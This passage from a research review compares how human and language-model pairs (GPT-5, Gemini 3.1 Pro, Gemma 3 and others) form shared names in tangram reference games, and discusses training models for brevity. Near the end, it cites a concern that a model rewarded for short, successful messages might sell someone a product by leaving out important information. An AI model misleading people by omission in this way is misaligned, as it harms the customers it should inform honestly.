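Both members of a pseudo-pair therefore had experience describing the target, but not with each other. The study measured the share of turns that contained at least one expression used by both partners. In human pairs this was about one turn in five. In human pseudo-pairs it hardly ever happened, with only 14 shared expressions in total across all 21 pseudo-pairs. For GPT-5, the share was about the same in real pairs (97.9%) as in pseudo-pairs (98.2%).

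The human pairs also needed less effort as the game went on. They went from about five turns per correct choice to about two, and their late descriptions contained about 30 per cent as many content words as their early ones. GPT-5 took two turns throughout and kept about 90 per cent of its content words. It succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds, but it failed more often later in the game, when a shared history should have helped most.

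The measure of shared wording is less informative when turns are long, though. GPT-5 turns averaged 59 words and human turns 7. If each word had a 5 per cent chance of belonging to a shared expression, a 7-word turn would contain one 30 per cent of the time and a 59-word turn 95 per cent of the time. With scores that close to the maximum, real GPT-5 pairs had little room to score higher than the pseudo-pairs. The real pairs did score slightly higher in the middle rounds on another measure, which tracked how much shared wording each pair produced over the course of the game.

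GPT-5 also had fewer chances to develop names. A game ended as soon as the speaker revealed the two-letter tag that identified the target, so GPT-5 pairs mentioned each figure 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. The study presents its comparison as a diagnostic check, not a causal test. The results are good evidence that most of the wording GPT-5 agents share comes from the model and the task, but they don't rule out a small contribution from the partner.

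### What the 99 per cent means

Jones and colleagues did not use pseudo-pairs, but they argue that the GPT-5 pairs formed genuine conventions because accuracy in the first block was only 56 per cent. If copies of GPT-5 simply understood each other's descriptions, they would have succeeded from the start.

The rise to 99 per cent shows that the agents used what happened in the game, but not that they adapted to each other. After each round, the listener learned which figure the speaker had meant, so from the second block on it could find the earlier description most like the new one and pick the same figure. This works well if the speaker describes each figure in nearly the same way every time, as GPT-5 did. If other copies of GPT-5 also describe the figures that way, a transcript from a different pair would help the listener just as much.

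Researchers could test this by replacing a pair's transcript with another pair's before the last block. If accuracy stayed near 99 per cent, the names would come from the model itself, but if it fell back towards 56 per cent, the pair would have developed its own. The same swap between human pairs should clearly reduce accuracy, since different pairs of people settle on different names.

The explanation also fits the mixed pairs. A person who reads "a diamond above a large triangle, with a thin parallelogram to the right" can't look up a 50-word description from ten rounds ago as easily as a model can. GPT-5 had trouble with a person's two-word analogy when it didn't recognize the same resemblance in the figure.

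### Listening with the right history

Models use a pair's history when they interpret messages. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, used transcripts of ten tangram games between people and asked four open-weight models to pick the target from each description. The models were Qwen 2.5 VL, the largest at 32 billion parameters, and versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Kimi VL. There were 12 figures, so a random guess would be right 8 per cent of the time.

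The researchers varied which earlier rounds a model saw before it had to choose, including rounds from the wrong game:

| Earlier rounds shown to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly above 8% |
| From other groups' games | 30% to 50% |
| From the same game | Up to about 80% |

Other groups' games helped the models less than the right game did, so the models were learning one group's names for the figures, not just getting practice at the task. Accuracy was also low when the researchers showed the models the right game but removed the earlier rounds about the target, so knowing that a group called one figure "the batman" didn't help the models predict what it would call another.

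People who read the same transcripts without having played did much better than the models on the first rounds. The models caught up quickly, but they had the advantage of seeing the correct answer to every earlier round, while people learned only whether their own choice was right. Models also did better when they saw a game's rounds in reverse order than when they saw them shuffled, but people did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that models may find it easier to work from an established name back to the longer descriptions it came from.

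*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) put eight newer models in the listener's role in a harder test. It used descriptions that people had written or spoken for a human partner, covering four sets of pictures (one of dogs, two of baskets, and one of tangrams). The model received either the full description, with or without the chance to ask questions, or one vague detail, with the chance to ask for more. In the hardest version it received nothing and had to find the target by asking yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4 answered the questions from the original description. The table gives the share of correct choices for three of the models, averaged over all four sets.

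| Listener | Full description | Full description, may ask | Vague detail, may ask | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 69.4% | 65.5% | 43.2% |

With tangrams, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 6 points of the human listeners, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-5.5 was 40 points behind. One model's result in this game is therefore a poor guide to how others of the same generation will do. The comparison also favours people, because each human listener got the description from a speaker who was talking to them and could respond to their questions.

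The eight models, including ones that OpenAI didn't make, generally understood GPT-5.4's descriptions better than people's. Human wording seems to be a separate difficulty for them, as Jones and colleagues' account would predict. Wang and Rambow also let three models follow the human pairs through four rounds, as the pairs' descriptions got shorter. The models improved with some sets of pictures but not others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro approached human accuracy in some cases.

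Asking questions helped most when a model already had some information. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with the tangrams only if the model could also ask questions, in which case the reasoning raised accuracy from 52 to 61 per cent. The models were overconfident, especially when they had little information, and they revised fewer than 2 per cent of their choices.

### Paying for words

Ordinary training doesn't seem to give a language model a reason to adapt its messages to a partner who is learning its names for things. People save effort by shortening a message, but a model loses nothing by writing 56 words, and it can reread the whole conversation before each reply. Several groups have therefore changed what the model is rewarded for.

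Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained Gemma 3 12B as a speaker in games with a simulated listener. Each game had four pictures, and each picture was the target five times. In every round the speaker wrote four possible descriptions, and the listener made a guess from each. Training taught the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description to any that was longer or had failed.

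Suppose the speaker tries "dancer", "leaping dancer", "leaping dancer with one arm up" and "figure with a diamond for a head", and the listener identifies the figure correctly only from the second and third. The speaker learns to prefer "leaping dancer" to the other three. The rule doesn't refer to earlier rounds, but the listener has seen them. On the figure's third appearance, "dancer" may be enough, and the speaker then learns to prefer it. The speaker therefore learns to write longer descriptions early in a game and shorter ones later.

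With human listeners, the trained speaker shortened its messages by 41 per cent over a game with photographs, while success rose by 16 per cent. With tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. People also responded faster to this speaker than to versions without the new training. The speaker had to be trained for both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate with photographs, but its messages grew 7 per cent longer over a game. When the speaker was trained only for brevity, its listener, GPT-5-mini, performed close to chance.

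This mixed pairing failed with GPT-5 but worked here with a much smaller model. The game was easier, though, with four pictures instead of ten, and the model only spoke. For the tangrams, the model had also first been trained on descriptions written by people, which may have led it to interpret the figures more as people do. Some of the human speakers in the study didn't shorten their messages either, so the contrast between people and models is less clear-cut than averages suggest.

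In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained language models to imitate human conversation, using television scripts in which characters mention the same thing repeatedly in fewer words. The models then shortened their messages by up to 26 per cent in repeated referential games, which weren't part of the training.

Neither result shows whether the short names are specific to the pair. A speaker that shortens its own description slightly each time a figure reappears would score well in both studies, whatever its partner does. Showing a new listener the speaker's last messages would help test this, as with the swapped transcripts.

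Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, aimed at short descriptions by a different route. They first trained a simulated listener on recordings of people's eye movements, so that it predicted where in a photograph a person would look after hearing each word. A speaker based on Molmo-7B, a model from 2024, then learned from these predictions. One reward gave each word credit for moving the listener's gaze towards the target:

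*r*ₜ = (*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ) / *d*₀,

where *d*ₜ is the distance between the predicted gaze and the target after word *t*. If the gaze starts 10 centimetres away, "man" brings it to 6 and "pink" to 0, the two words earn 0.4 and 0.6. A word that leaves the gaze where it was earns nothing. A simpler reward credited the whole description if the gaze landed on the target at any point.

| Speaker | Success with people | Words per description |
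|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Gaze reward, whole description | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Gaze reward, word by word | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| Reward for the listener's final choice only | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Descriptions written by people | 92.5% | 3.4 |

No version combined 80.0 per cent accuracy with a description length of 4.0 words. The word-by-word reward cut the length by three quarters without reducing accuracy. The simpler reward, based on the final choice, shortened descriptions less but raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points, making its speaker the most accurate of the trained speakers in the table. Each description was of a new photograph and for a listener who never returned, so the study is about brevity in general, which a speaker could learn without distinguishing between listeners.

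### Newer models and partners who want something else

The GPT-5 results date from 2025 and don't show the limit of what models can do. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are from the first half of 2026 and were tested only as listeners. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, whose programs coordinated well with unfamiliar partners in the cooking and card games. Those programs followed plans that the models had two hours to test, so their success doesn't show how well the models would adapt their words during a conversation.

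Hernandez and Wilson (2026) report in *PARLEY* that pairs of GPT-4o agents solved a tangram task in 34 of 100 conversations. The paper was published in November 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. Their most useful finding is that, across four kinds of puzzle, agents in unsuccessful conversations kept repeating an approach that the feedback had already shown to be wrong. When the researchers added instructions aimed at the common failures, average success rose from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent.

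All these games reward both partners when the listener chooses correctly. They may use different words or see different things in a figure, but they always have the same goal. Vaduguru and colleagues point out that this shared goal matters outside the laboratory, where a model trained for short, successful messages might sell somebody a product quickly by leaving out important information.

A shared name can also hide a difference in preferences. Suppose an asker and a local who likes hot food call the left restaurant, which serves it, "the good one". With a local who likes cold food, the asker uses the same phrase for the right restaurant. A referential game would give both pairs a perfect score and count the two uses as different conventions. If the restaurants then exchange menus, both locals will use "the good one" for the other building, because they use the phrase for whichever restaurant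 serves the food they like. An asker that had learned only which restaurant each local called "the good one" would misunderstand them both.

Tangram games can't test for this, because the figures have no changing properties that a partner could like or dislike. A test would need targets whose properties change during the game, and partners who disagree about which properties are good.
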